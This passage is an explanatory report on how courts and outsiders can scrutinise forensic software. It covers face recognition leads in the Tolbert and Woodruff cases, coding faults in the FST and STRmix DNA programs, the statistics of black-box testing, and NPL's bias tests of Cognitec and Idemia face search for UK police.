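Judges, as well as defendants, may need to know about a software search. Before a trial, a judge may have to decide whether police have probable cause, meaning good enough grounds to arrest someone or search their home. In the Ohio case of Qeyeon Tolbert, the judge who made that decision did not know that Tolbert's name had come from face recognition.

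In February 2024 a camera in Cleveland recorded a man in a dark tracksuit shooting another man in the back. The gunman ran towards an apartment building. About a week later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go from the area of the same building to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a fusion centre, an office that shares intelligence among police forces. The centre used software from Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs taken from the internet.

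The search returned at least eight photographs, according to the ACLU, and the centre described Tolbert as a "likely match". The centre warned in its report that search results were investigative leads and that police must verify them independently. But Detective Michael Legg told the judge in his sworn application that police had "received an identification" through the centre. He did not mention face recognition, the other photographs or the warning. The judge approved the search, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in Tolbert's apartment.

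In January 2025 a trial judge excluded everything police had found there, likening the centre to an anonymous informant whose information was "admittedly unreliable". The comparison with a tip usually helps the police, but here it counted against them, because a judge will want to know what supports an anonymous tip.

In *State v. Tolbert*, Calabrese (2025) reversed that decision for an Ohio appeal court on 25 September 2025. She said the trial judge should have decided whether Legg had made a false statement deliberately or recklessly, and whether the rest of his application would have justified the search without it. The judge also had to consider whether Legg had presented an important inference of his own as a fact. She sent the case back for those findings without holding that the warrant was valid.

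The trial court then excluded the evidence again. The state has appealed that ruling, the latest in the case. In April 2026 the ACLU and its partners filed their brief in this second appeal, arguing that the remaining facts could not justify the search.

Their argument is weaker on this point than on the misleading word "identification". Apart from the name, Legg had reported that the gunman ran towards the building and that police later watched a man who looked like him go in and out of its front entrance, which opened directly into the apartment they wanted to search. But Tolbert's lawyers said that cameras had not shown the gunman entering that building on the night of the shooting, and had shown him entering and leaving a different one. An appeal court could reasonably decide either way.

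Whoever wins, the most useful disclosure in *Tolbert* would have taken little effort. Legg could have written that face recognition software had suggested several people and that the centre thought one of them was a likely match. Clearview would not have had to reveal any trade secret.

### When a match is not enough for an arrest

Courts have started to limit what police may do with a match, whatever they disclose about the software. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied only on a face match to identify him as a cheque fraudster. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge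 also refused, at this early stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits.

Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit was less successful. Detroit police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software falsely matched her and a witness picked her from a photo array. She spent ten hours in jail. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

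The two cases suggest that adding a photo array to a match can justify an arrest that the match alone would not, even if the witness has only repeated the software's error. According to Dillon's lawyers, Detroit and the state of Indiana now forbid police to arrest someone based only on a face match and a photo array.

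## Can testing without the code find the errors that matter?

Perlin and the judges who agree with him expect tests on known samples to expose a faulty program. Defence experts reply that such tests miss some faults. Two DNA programs, New York's Forensic Statistical Tool and STRmix, provide a check on these claims because their faults are public, as is much of how people found them.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

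New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's DNA laboratory, developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the office refused for years to let defence experts examine the program, even under a protective order. The office withheld the working program as well as the code, so the experts could not do black-box tests either.

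In June 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal court in New York ordered the office to produce the code. The defence experts who read it found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which contradicted the method the office had described in journals and sworn testimony. At each locus, the function added up the population frequencies of all the alleles in the evidence. If the total reached 97% in any of four population groups, it removed the locus from the calculation without warning the analyst.

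The function seems to have been a quick repair. Allele frequencies at a locus should never add up to more than 100%, but in FST they sometimes did. The office took FST offline soon after launching it in April 2011, changed it, and had it running again by June. The office did not report the change to the state commission that had approved FST.

If the alleles on a swab make up 97% of those in the population at a locus, about 6% of people (1 − 0.97²) have at least one allele that is not on the swab. By removing such a locus, FST discarded evidence that those people did not contribute.

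Matthews and colleagues, who include Adams and two New York defence lawyers, measured the effect on the 439 mixtures that the office had used to validate FST. The function removed data from 104 of them. The researchers then compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, both with and without the function. Turning the function on changed five results from not favouring inclusion to favouring it.

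They conclude that the function skewed results towards false inclusion, but their table gives this only limited support. It shows 23 false inclusions in 28,000 comparisons both with the function on and with it off, because the function added five and removed five others. The effect on true contributors was clearer, as three went from a correct inclusion to a false exclusion and only one went the other way.

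Eugene Lien, an assistant director at the office, swore in 2017 that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so had not needed the commission's approval. That is hard to accept, because the rule removed data from almost a quarter of the validation mixtures. Still, Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants.

In October 2017, Judge Valerie Caproni lifted the protective order in *Johnson* at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017) reports that the office did not oppose the request. Its general counsel wrote that it "continues to stand behind the science". By then the office had replaced FST with STRmix.

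Cen and colleagues argue that nobody could have discovered the removal of loci without the code. They are right about the usual kind of test, because a trial that counted only false inclusions would have found the same number whether or not the software removed loci.

But someone with a working copy could have found the function by running one mixture against two invented suspects whose profiles differ at a single locus. If the ratio stays exactly the same, the program is probably ignoring that locus. Repeating this for every locus in a few dozen mixtures would very likely have exposed the function. A tester could also write a second program from the published method and compare the two. Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, built a near clone of FST's model to study the function, though they already knew what to look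 for.

FST therefore shows that code review can find an error that ordinary trials miss. It is weaker evidence that only code review could have found the error, because the office had kept outsiders from testing the program as well as from reading its code.

### The STRmix coding faults

Faults in STRmix affected 60 cases in Australia, according to The Markup. STRmix (2016) describes two early faults, both found without a review of the code in court. An outside laboratory caught the first, which had a tiny effect, by repeating the calculations by hand. The second was found after Queensland's health department raised a case with the South Australian forensic laboratory in December 2014. The developers sent users a corrected version within a week.

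The second fault occurred only in an unusual combination of circumstances. The analyst had to assume that a known person, such as the victim, had contributed to the mixture, along with the suspect and at least one stranger. The suspect also had to fit at every locus, and it had to be possible for the stranger to have the same profile as the known person. This could happen when an analyst assumed more contributors than the DNA required. In STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, the developers say they had thought the combination unlikely and had not specifically tested it.

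South Australia's laboratory found 15 affected calculations out of about 17,000, and New Zealand's found that seven profiles out of about 3,700 needed another look. South Australia reissued statements containing six likelihood ratios. The developers published these ratios as logarithms, and the table gives the converted values.

| Ratio before the correction | Ratio afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
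| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 10 | 6 | 1.6 times |
| 25 | 16 | 1.6 times |
| 12.6 million | 500,000 | 25 times |
| 15.8 billion | 2 billion | 8 times |

All six moved in the defendant's favour. Some of the change may be chance, because STRmix uses random simulation and gives a slightly different ratio on each run. The developers know of no false inclusion caused by the fault. However, their statement gives no such figures for Queensland, where most of the 60 cases seem to have been. They also say that the newspaper report on those cases contains errors, but do not identify them.

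Black-box testing could have triggered this fault, since the developers later reproduced it by entering too many contributors. Noticing it would have been harder, because 12.6 million and 500,000 both pass a test that checks only whether a contributor's ratio is above 1. The tester would need to compare the result with a second calculation.

In their declaration for Lafon Ellis, Heimdahl and Matthews said that flaws in STRmix and FST had often gone undiscovered until someone reviewed the code for a court case. That description fits FST but not these two STRmix faults. STRmix's developers credit their published formulas and the detailed diagnostics that come with each result for the discovery of these faults, because they let users check individual calculations. Such checking goes beyond strict black-box testing but does not require the code.

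By May 2024 the developers had listed fifteen coding faults that could affect the ratio. A few of these are much more likely to be caught by a programmer reading the code than by a laboratory running samples. For example, early versions chose the starting point for their random numbers by multiplying together the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and one in the morning the hour is zero, so every run started in that hour used the same starting point. An analyst who repeated a run at that time to check that the answer was stable would have been falsely reassured.

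Another fault appeared when a simulation ran for more than 2,147,483,647 steps, the largest number the program could store. The developers had fixed it in one series of versions, then accidentally undone the fix while making the code more efficient. Most affected runs stopped with an error message, but a few finished with a wrong ratio, usually too low, which could exclude a true contributor. The fault was present in versions 2.4 to 2.7.0, including the 2.5.11 used in Caneiro's case. Martin had criticised that version for lacking a safeguard against oversized numbers.

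### What a clean test record can prove

Even a fault that testers would recognise may be too rare for them to meet. Suppose a program has a false-positive rate of p, and a tester makes n independent comparisons with people who did not contribute. The chance of seeing no false positives at all is

(1 − p)^n.

If the software's error rate is above about 3/n, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is below 5%. So after n tests without an error, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

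Suppose Hunter Anderson's lawyers had run all of the roughly 27,000 profiles the government offered them, and no stranger had received a high ratio. That would have supported a false-positive rate of at most about 1 in 9,000, which is useful but far from the figure of 1 in 146 trillion that Bove repeats from Perlin's testimony. To support that figure directly, a tester would need about 438 trillion comparisons without a false positive.

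Even if Buckleton's nine billion STRmix comparisons were all independent, and no stranger in any of them had reached a given likelihood ratio, they would show only that strangers reach that ratio in at most about 1 in 3 billion comparisons. They were probably not independent, because testers usually compare each person with many mixtures and each mixture with many people.

The Virginia study of TrueAllele also reused its data, and its false match rate of one in a million for ratios between 100 and 10,000 comes from a single false match. Even if the comparisons had been independent, that result would have been compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 210,000.

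### What one in 146 trillion rests on

Perlin's figure must therefore come from a calculation, and there is sound mathematics behind it. To find the average likelihood ratio among non-contributors, multiply the ratio for each possible piece of evidence e, shown in square brackets below, by the probability that e arises when the person did not contribute, and add up the results:

Σ P(e | did not contribute) × [P(e | contributed) ÷ P(e | did not contribute)] = Σ P(e | contributed) = 1.

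The two probabilities for non-contributors cancel, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1, or slightly less if some evidence could arise only from a contributor. So if the program calculates its ratios correctly, the average ratio for non-contributors is no more than 1.

The average ratio among non-contributors cannot exceed 1, which limits how many of them can have a high ratio. If one non-contributor in 50 had a ratio of 100 or more, those people alone would raise the average to at least 2, since no ratio is negative. More generally, if a share q of non-contributors has a ratio of at least x, the average is at least q times x, so q cannot exceed 1/x.

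For Anderson's ratio of 11.5 trillion, the upper limit is 1 in 11.5 trillion. Perlin's figure is about 13 times smaller, which is consistent with that limit. Slides from Cybergenetics (2025) show how the company can calculate such a rate. Its older method compared genotypes with 10,000 reference profiles. The newer one calculates an "exact" distribution of ratios for non-contributors from the genotypes alone.

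According to the slides, this shows that a program can be validated without laboratory samples from known contributors. That seems inconsistent with Perlin's complaint that defence lawyers, unlike real scientists, never test TrueAllele on data. The mathematics is also not enough to support the slides' conclusion.

In the simplified calculation at the start of this account, the ratio at a locus was the weight the program puts on the suspect's genotype, divided by how common that genotype is. When this ratio is averaged over random strangers, the frequencies cancel, leaving the sum of the weights. The average is therefore 1 even if the program has put the weights on the wrong genotypes.

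A broken program could ignore the swab and put all its weight on one full genotype picked at random, which one person in a trillion has. It would give anyone with that genotype a ratio of a trillion and everyone else a ratio of zero. Its false-positive rate would be one in a trillion, as the mathematics requires, but its ratios would be worthless. Tests on strangers would never reveal the problem, but a test on a few true contributors would, because the program would exclude them.

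The same reasoning helps Perlin in one respect. If Anderson's profile played no part in setting the weights, a program with badly wrong weights would have been extremely unlikely to match him by luck. His high ratio is therefore strong evidence against coincidence, even if the code has some mistakes, but it does not show that 11.5 trillion is the correct measure of the evidence's strength.

It may also explain why FST's error rate did not change. The function chose which loci to remove based on the mixture, without regard to the suspect. The remaining loci could still give a valid ratio, though from less evidence. People who had not contributed to the mixture were no worse off as a group, but the function could remove the one locus that favoured a particular defendant.

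Rare faults are also hard to detect in these averages. Suppose one calculation in a thousand comes out ten times too high, roughly the frequency and size of STRmix's second fault in South Australia. The upper limit on the share of non-contributors who reach x then rises from 1/x to 1.009/x. No realistic test could detect a change of less than 1%, but a tenfold error might matter a great deal to the defendant.

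Coincidence is also only one way for an innocent person to match. The calculation assumes that the true contributor is unrelated to the suspect. In Caneiro's case, where the samples might have contained DNA from several members of one family, Lerer argued that relatives of a true contributor run a significant risk of a high ratio. The calculation also doesn't cover contamination or a mislabelled tube. If a laboratory mixed up one sample in a million, that mistake would be 146 million times as likely as the coincidence Perlin described. Contamination is a concern even in controlled work. Some of FST's validation samples contained DNA from people the laboratory had not asked to touch the objects, although it had first cleaned some of the objects with bleach and ethanol.

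One in 146 trillion is thus the chance of a coincidence among unrelated people, assuming the population figures are right and the program's arithmetic is correct. Brann was right not to treat it as the method's error rate.

### When two programs disagree

Comparing programs is another way to look for errors without the code. The psychologist and lawyer William Thompson examined a federal drug case in California in which he had advised the prosecutors. The defence had asked for DNA tests on a plastic bag of drugs. Results from both STRmix and TrueAllele favoured the defendant, but by very different amounts. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not having contributed DNA, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

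The difference between the two programs' results could have mattered. If the other evidence had made it 90% likely that his DNA was on the bag, STRmix's result would have lowered that to about 27%, and TrueAllele's to less than 1 in 100,000. The prosecutors tried to have the DNA evidence excluded, but the defendant accepted a plea offer before the judge ruled.

Thompson traced the gap to several differences in how the programs modelled the data. One was the peak-height threshold, below which a laboratory ignores a signal because it may be noise. Thompson also criticised TrueAllele for using an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some loci, and concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

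Both developers blamed the threshold. *Commentary on* (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024), a letter from Perlin's side, says that TrueAllele used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. A separate reply from a group on the STRmix side, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), argues that different inputs should be expected to give different ratios. Each side reran STRmix with lower thresholds. The table gives the ratios in favour of the defendant not having contributed, with thresholds in the standard units of peak height.

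| Program and who ran it | Threshold | Assumed contributors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, in the case | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| STRmix, rerun by the STRmix side | 25 | 2 | 125,000 |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin's side | 20 | 2 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin's side | 10 | 2 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix, rerun by the STRmix side | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| TrueAllele, in the case | No fixed threshold | 2 | 1.2 to 16.7 million |

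The reruns support the developers' explanation. STRmix's result came much closer to TrueAllele's when it was given more of the faint peaks, so we need not assume a coding fault in either program. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 increased the number of peaks from 38 to 54 but made the ratio about six times weaker. This is an exception to the claim by Perlin's side that more data gave more information.

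The reruns also support Thompson's broader point. A choice the laboratory made long before this case changed the ratio by a factor of more than a million. Assuming a third contributor removed almost all the weight of the evidence. The STRmix side saw no sign of a third person in the data, so that result shows the danger of a bad assumption but isn't a serious alternative answer.

Thompson recommended repeating such analyses with different thresholds and reporting any large differences. The STRmix side objected that this would leave an analyst with several likelihood ratios and no way to tell which was best, and would invite "LR shopping". Such shopping is a real risk mainly when the analyst can choose which result to report. A laboratory could fix the extra runs in advance and disclose them all. The jury would have more to consider, but the defence would know how much the result depended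 on the settings.

Programs often agree much better than this. The April 2026 review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that ratios from STRmix and the open-source EuroForMix matched to four significant figures on samples from one person and were generally within a factor of ten of each other on mixtures. In *Anderson*, decided in March 2026, the three programs that gave ratios in the trillions also agreed within a factor of ten, though the simpler programs gave far lower ratios.

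Agreement between separately written programs is evidence against large coding errors, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same one. It is weaker evidence for the assumptions that the programs share. Comparing programs would also miss many smaller faults. If two sound programs can differ by a factor of ten, a tester has no reason to suspect a coding fault that makes one result ten times too high. Most of the changes in South Australia's reissued results were less than tenfold.

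Comparing two programs also cannot show which one is right. The STRmix side borrows an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger. If two weather forecasters disagree, a listener learns only that forecasts can differ. It is more useful to know that one has been right 90% of the time and the other 50%.

For DNA software, that record has to come from mixtures whose contributors are known. Thompson and the STRmix side agree on this, despite their quarrel. Thompson (2023) notes in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* that the US president's science advisers also endorsed Buckleton's view that test samples should resemble those in casework. A laboratory could prepare two-person mixtures with DNA as faint as that from the plastic bag and run them at thresholds of 10 and 40 to see which gives the more trustworthy ratios, which reading either program's code would not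 reveal.

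## Can an outsider tell what a similarity score means?

A face search returns a similarity score on a scale the developer invented, unlike a DNA program's likelihood ratio, which has the same definition whoever makes the software. An outsider must therefore first find out what the score means. This process is called calibration, and it does not require the code.

### Calibrating a closed system

The tester collects pairs of photographs, some showing the same person and some showing two different people, runs them through the software and records the scores. The table gives invented results for 10,000 same-person pairs and a million different-person pairs.

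| Score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 200 | 990,000 | 0.02 |
| 60 to 70 | 800 | 9,000 | 9 |
| 70 to 80 | 2,000 | 900 | 220 |
| 80 to 90 | 4,000 | 90 | 4,400 |
| Above 90 | 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 |

The last column divides the share of same-person pairs in a band by the share of different-person pairs. For scores between 80 and 90, that is 40% divided by 0.009%, or about 4,400. If a suspect is one of 10,000 people who are equally likely given the other evidence, a score of 82 raises the probability that he is the person in the picture to about 31%.

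The same table gives error rates for any threshold. At 80, the software misses 30% of same-person pairs and has a false match rate of 0.01%. An analyst who knows only that a score passed 80 would divide 70% by 0.01% and get a likelihood ratio of 7,000. That is too high for the suspect's picture, which scored 82, because the calculation also includes pairs with much stronger scores, above 90.

High scores are the hardest to calibrate. The ratio of 30,000 depends on just ten different-person pairs, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 16,000 to 63,000 because of sampling error alone.

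These results hold only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose the tester repeats the test with blurred pictures, and 5% of same-person pairs and 0.05% of different-person pairs score between 80 and 90. The likelihood ratio for a score of 82 falls from 4,400 to 100, and the probability in the example falls from 31% to 1%.

The tester should use pairs of strangers who are similar in sex, age and ethnicity, because a police suspect usually fits the offender's description. Two people picked at random often differ in these ways, which makes them easy to tell apart. Each new version of the software needs a new calibration, since the developer may have changed the scale, as Innovatrics appears to have done with its fingerprint scores.

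A search result is harder to interpret because the software picks the highest score in the gallery. With the invented figures, a gallery of 10,000 strangers would contain on average one who scores above 80. To learn what a search result means, a tester should therefore run whole searches, with and without the right person in the gallery, and record the best score each time.

### The test of Cognitec

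The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has done this for software that British police use. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, police make about 25,000 searches a month of the Police National Database, which holds roughly 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They use an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned NPL to test it, and NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for the version in use, FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5.

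The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. Some photographs were custody-style portraits, and the rest were selfies and phone and digital camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors. The faces were large and mostly clear, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The gallery held about 180,000 images, nearly all custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers for Asian, Black and White women and men.

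NPL ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the gallery. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 searches and second in two, and the software could not process the image in the remaining search. NPL also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose picture was not in the gallery, where any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

Each cell below gives two percentages. The first is the true positive identification rate, which here means the share of searches for people in the gallery that returned the right person among the top two candidates and above the threshold. The second is the false positive identification rate.

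| Group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9 / 0.0 | 97.4 / 0.2 | 99.0 / 2.7 | 99.5 / 13.1 | 99.8 / 32.6 |
| Women | 92.9 / 0.0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 98.9 / 3.8 | 99.4 / 18.7 | 99.7 / 41.7 |
| Men | 90.8 / 0.0 | 97.3 / 0.1 | 99.0 / 1.5 | 99.6 / 7.3 | 99.9 / 23.2 |
| Asian | 97.9 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 0.2 | 99.4 / 4.0 | 100.0 / 18.6 | 100.0 / 43.7 |
| Black | 86.9 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 0.6 | 99.2 / 5.5 | 99.5 / 23.7 | 99.8 / 51.0 |
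| White | 91.3 / 0.0 | 96.9 / 0.0 | 98.7 / 0.04 | 99.1 / 2.4 | 99.7 / 11.6 |
| Asian women | 96.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 3.0 | 100.0 / 20.9 | 100.0 / 48.0 |
| Asian men | 99.0 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 0.4 | 99.6 / 5.3 | 100.0 / 15.8 | 100.0 / 38.6 |
| Black women | 90.1 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 1.2 | 99.4 / 9.9 | 99.5 / 38.5 | 99.7 / 71.6 |
| Black men | 83.0 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 0.0 | 98.9 / 0.4 | 99.5 / 6.2 | 99.9 / 26.8 |
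| White women | 92.1 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 0.0 | 98.6 / 0.1 | 98.9 / 3.2 | 99.5 / 14.9 |
| White men | 90.5 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.3 / 1.6 | 99.8 / 8.4 |
| Aged 12–20 | 90.1 / 0.0 | 95.6 / 0.3 | 97.9 / 3.3 | 98.9 / 13.5 | 99.5 / 33.8 |
| Aged 21–29 | 92.1 / 0.0 | 97.2 / 0.7 | 99.3 / 5.2 | 99.4 / 20.0 | 99.7 / 44.5 |
| Aged 30–41 | 93.9 / 0.0 | 99.1 / 0.0 | 99.4 / 2.2 | 99.8 / 15.2 | 100.0 / 36.9 |
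| Aged 42–76 | 91.4 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 99.3 / 0.1 | 99.7 / 3.9 | 100.0 / 15.7 |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a false candidate about one time in ten. For White women, the rate was about one in a thousand. The ratio of almost 100 to 1 is uncertain because so few searches for White women returned a false candidate. The standard error for all White volunteers is as large as their false positive rate, which suggests that one person accounted for all their false positives. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio is only about 5 to 1, but the gap between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

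A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed 17% of Black men and only 1% of Asian men. By the rule of three, finding no false positives in 3,914 searches would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,300, and that limit should be higher because the searches involved only 401 people.

NPL points out that a false positive affects someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the probe. It estimated who these people would be if the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the false top candidates, though they account for only 1% of the arrests NPL used. White men would make up 29% of the false candidates and account for 69% of the arrests. NPL's gallery held equal numbers of each group, so the shares in a real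 search would differ.

### What one Cognitec score is worth

NPL did not publish likelihood ratios, but anyone can estimate them from its table. Subtracting the rates at one threshold from the rates at the next gives the share of searches whose best candidate scored between the two. The estimates are rough because NPL rounded the rates and some score ranges contain few searches.

| Candidate's score | Searches with the right person in the gallery | Searches without | Ratio |
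|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | Too high to measure |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | About 28 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 0.02 |

On these images, a top score of 0.82 was slightly more common when the right person was missing from the gallery. If half of all searches are for people in the gallery, a top candidate scoring 0.82 has about a 39% chance of being the right person, and one scoring 0.87 has about a 96% chance. If police set the threshold at 0.80, both would appear on the list, and an officer told only that the software had found a "match" could not tell them apart.

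The meaning of the score also depends on who is in the picture. For scores between 0.80 and 0.85, the ratio is about 0.2 in searches for Black women, which points away from a correct match, and about 9 in searches for Black men, which points towards one. The figure for Black men relies on only a few false positives.

### The test of Idemia

The Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's algorithm with one from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested Idemia's algorithm on the same volunteers and nearly the same gallery, using a program that Idemia supplied. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the right person came first in all 3,513 searches. The correct matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922. When the right person was missing from the gallery, the highest score in each search was between 1,077 and 3,051. Any threshold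 between those ranges, such as 3,500, therefore gave no errors for any group.

Differences between groups appeared when NPL moved the threshold outside the gap. With the threshold below the gap, the software still found everyone it should have but also returned some strangers. With the threshold above the gap, it returned no strangers but missed some of the people it should have found. The table gives the error that varied between groups in each case.

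| Group | False positives at 1860 | at 2010 | at 2212 | at 2343 | True positives at 6040 | at 6660 | at 7727 | at 8640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Women | 11.1% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Men | 8.8% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 92.6% |
| Asian | 11.8% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
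| Black | 11.9% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 92.5% | 85.1% |
| White | 7.8% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 98.8% | 97.5% | 95.2% | 89.7% |
| Asian women | 11.1% | 5.9% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 93.5% |
| Asian men | 12.6% | 6.7% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Black women | 15.6% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 90.2% | 82.0% |
| Black men | 7.5% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 88.8% |
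| White women | 7.9% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| White men | 7.8% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Aged 12–20 | 12.0% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 98.3% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 12.9% | 8.2% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Aged 30–41 | 9.5% | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 95.9% | 90.9% |
| Aged 42–76 | 5.8% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 96.6% | 91.7% |

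This result is much better than Cognitec's, but "no errors" needs qualifying. NPL found the gap in the same searches it then used to report perfect accuracy, so a new set of faces might narrow or close it. NPL also left comparisons between two volunteers who were identical twins out of the false positive rates, although the twins scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person usually do.

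NPL treats a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. With only 401 volunteers, even quite large differences can be statistically insignificant. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, yet the variation across the six groups was not significant. Only the difference by age was significant.

NPL identified the algorithm by its maker, Idemia, and its intended use, but gave no version number. The John Lennon score of 6803.72 in Grother's talk also came from an Idemia algorithm. It would fall well inside the same-person range here, but only if the two algorithms use the same scale.

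Scores from different companies are even less comparable. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier NPL test of NEC's NeoFace software, which also scores from zero to one, found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6. A police force that used the same threshold with Cognitec's software would get many false candidates, since even at the stricter 0.70, a third of NPL's searches for people who weren't in the database returned one.

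POST, Parliament's research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live face recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct at a threshold of 0.6. Those alerts came from cameras checking passers-by against a watchlist, so they are weak evidence about a search of 19 million custody photographs.

### How police changed the threshold

NPL's work began to affect policing well before the public could read it. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Police*, Home Office minister Jones (2026) said that the department received initial findings of possible bias in March 2024. Ministers learned of them that October. NPL delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published an updated version in December.

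*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, reports that police chiefs were told in September 2024 that the system was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, according to its own documents. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change a month later.

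The forces had a reasonable concern, because a threshold that hides lookalikes can also hide offenders. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads they lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the correct matches. If police images scored like NPL's, most of the missing results would have been wrong. If police images were much worse, many correct matches may have scored too low to appear. Police could have found out which was true by checking how many of the hidden candidates turned out to be the right person.

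The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police were using, but the Home Office disclosed that at this setting the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In NPL's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate. At those thresholds, at least 2.7% of searches for absent people returned a false candidate, rising to at least 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office's summary states only that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

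The information regulator had not known about the bias either. Emily Keaney, the deputy commissioner, said in the Information Commissioner's Office *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. That was about 20 months after the Home Office received the first findings. Elected police commissioners also criticised the system. *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, by Preston, Lowe and colleagues, called its bias "concerning" and "in-built".

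The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at every possible match, and that police must find other evidence before acting on it. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database by November 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but a force can report a wrongful arrest only if it recognises the mistake. NPL did not test how well the human reviewers corrected the software's bias.

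The police inspectorate for England and Wales has since examined how police use these searches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's findings. Officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough checks, and did not always record their use of the software. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

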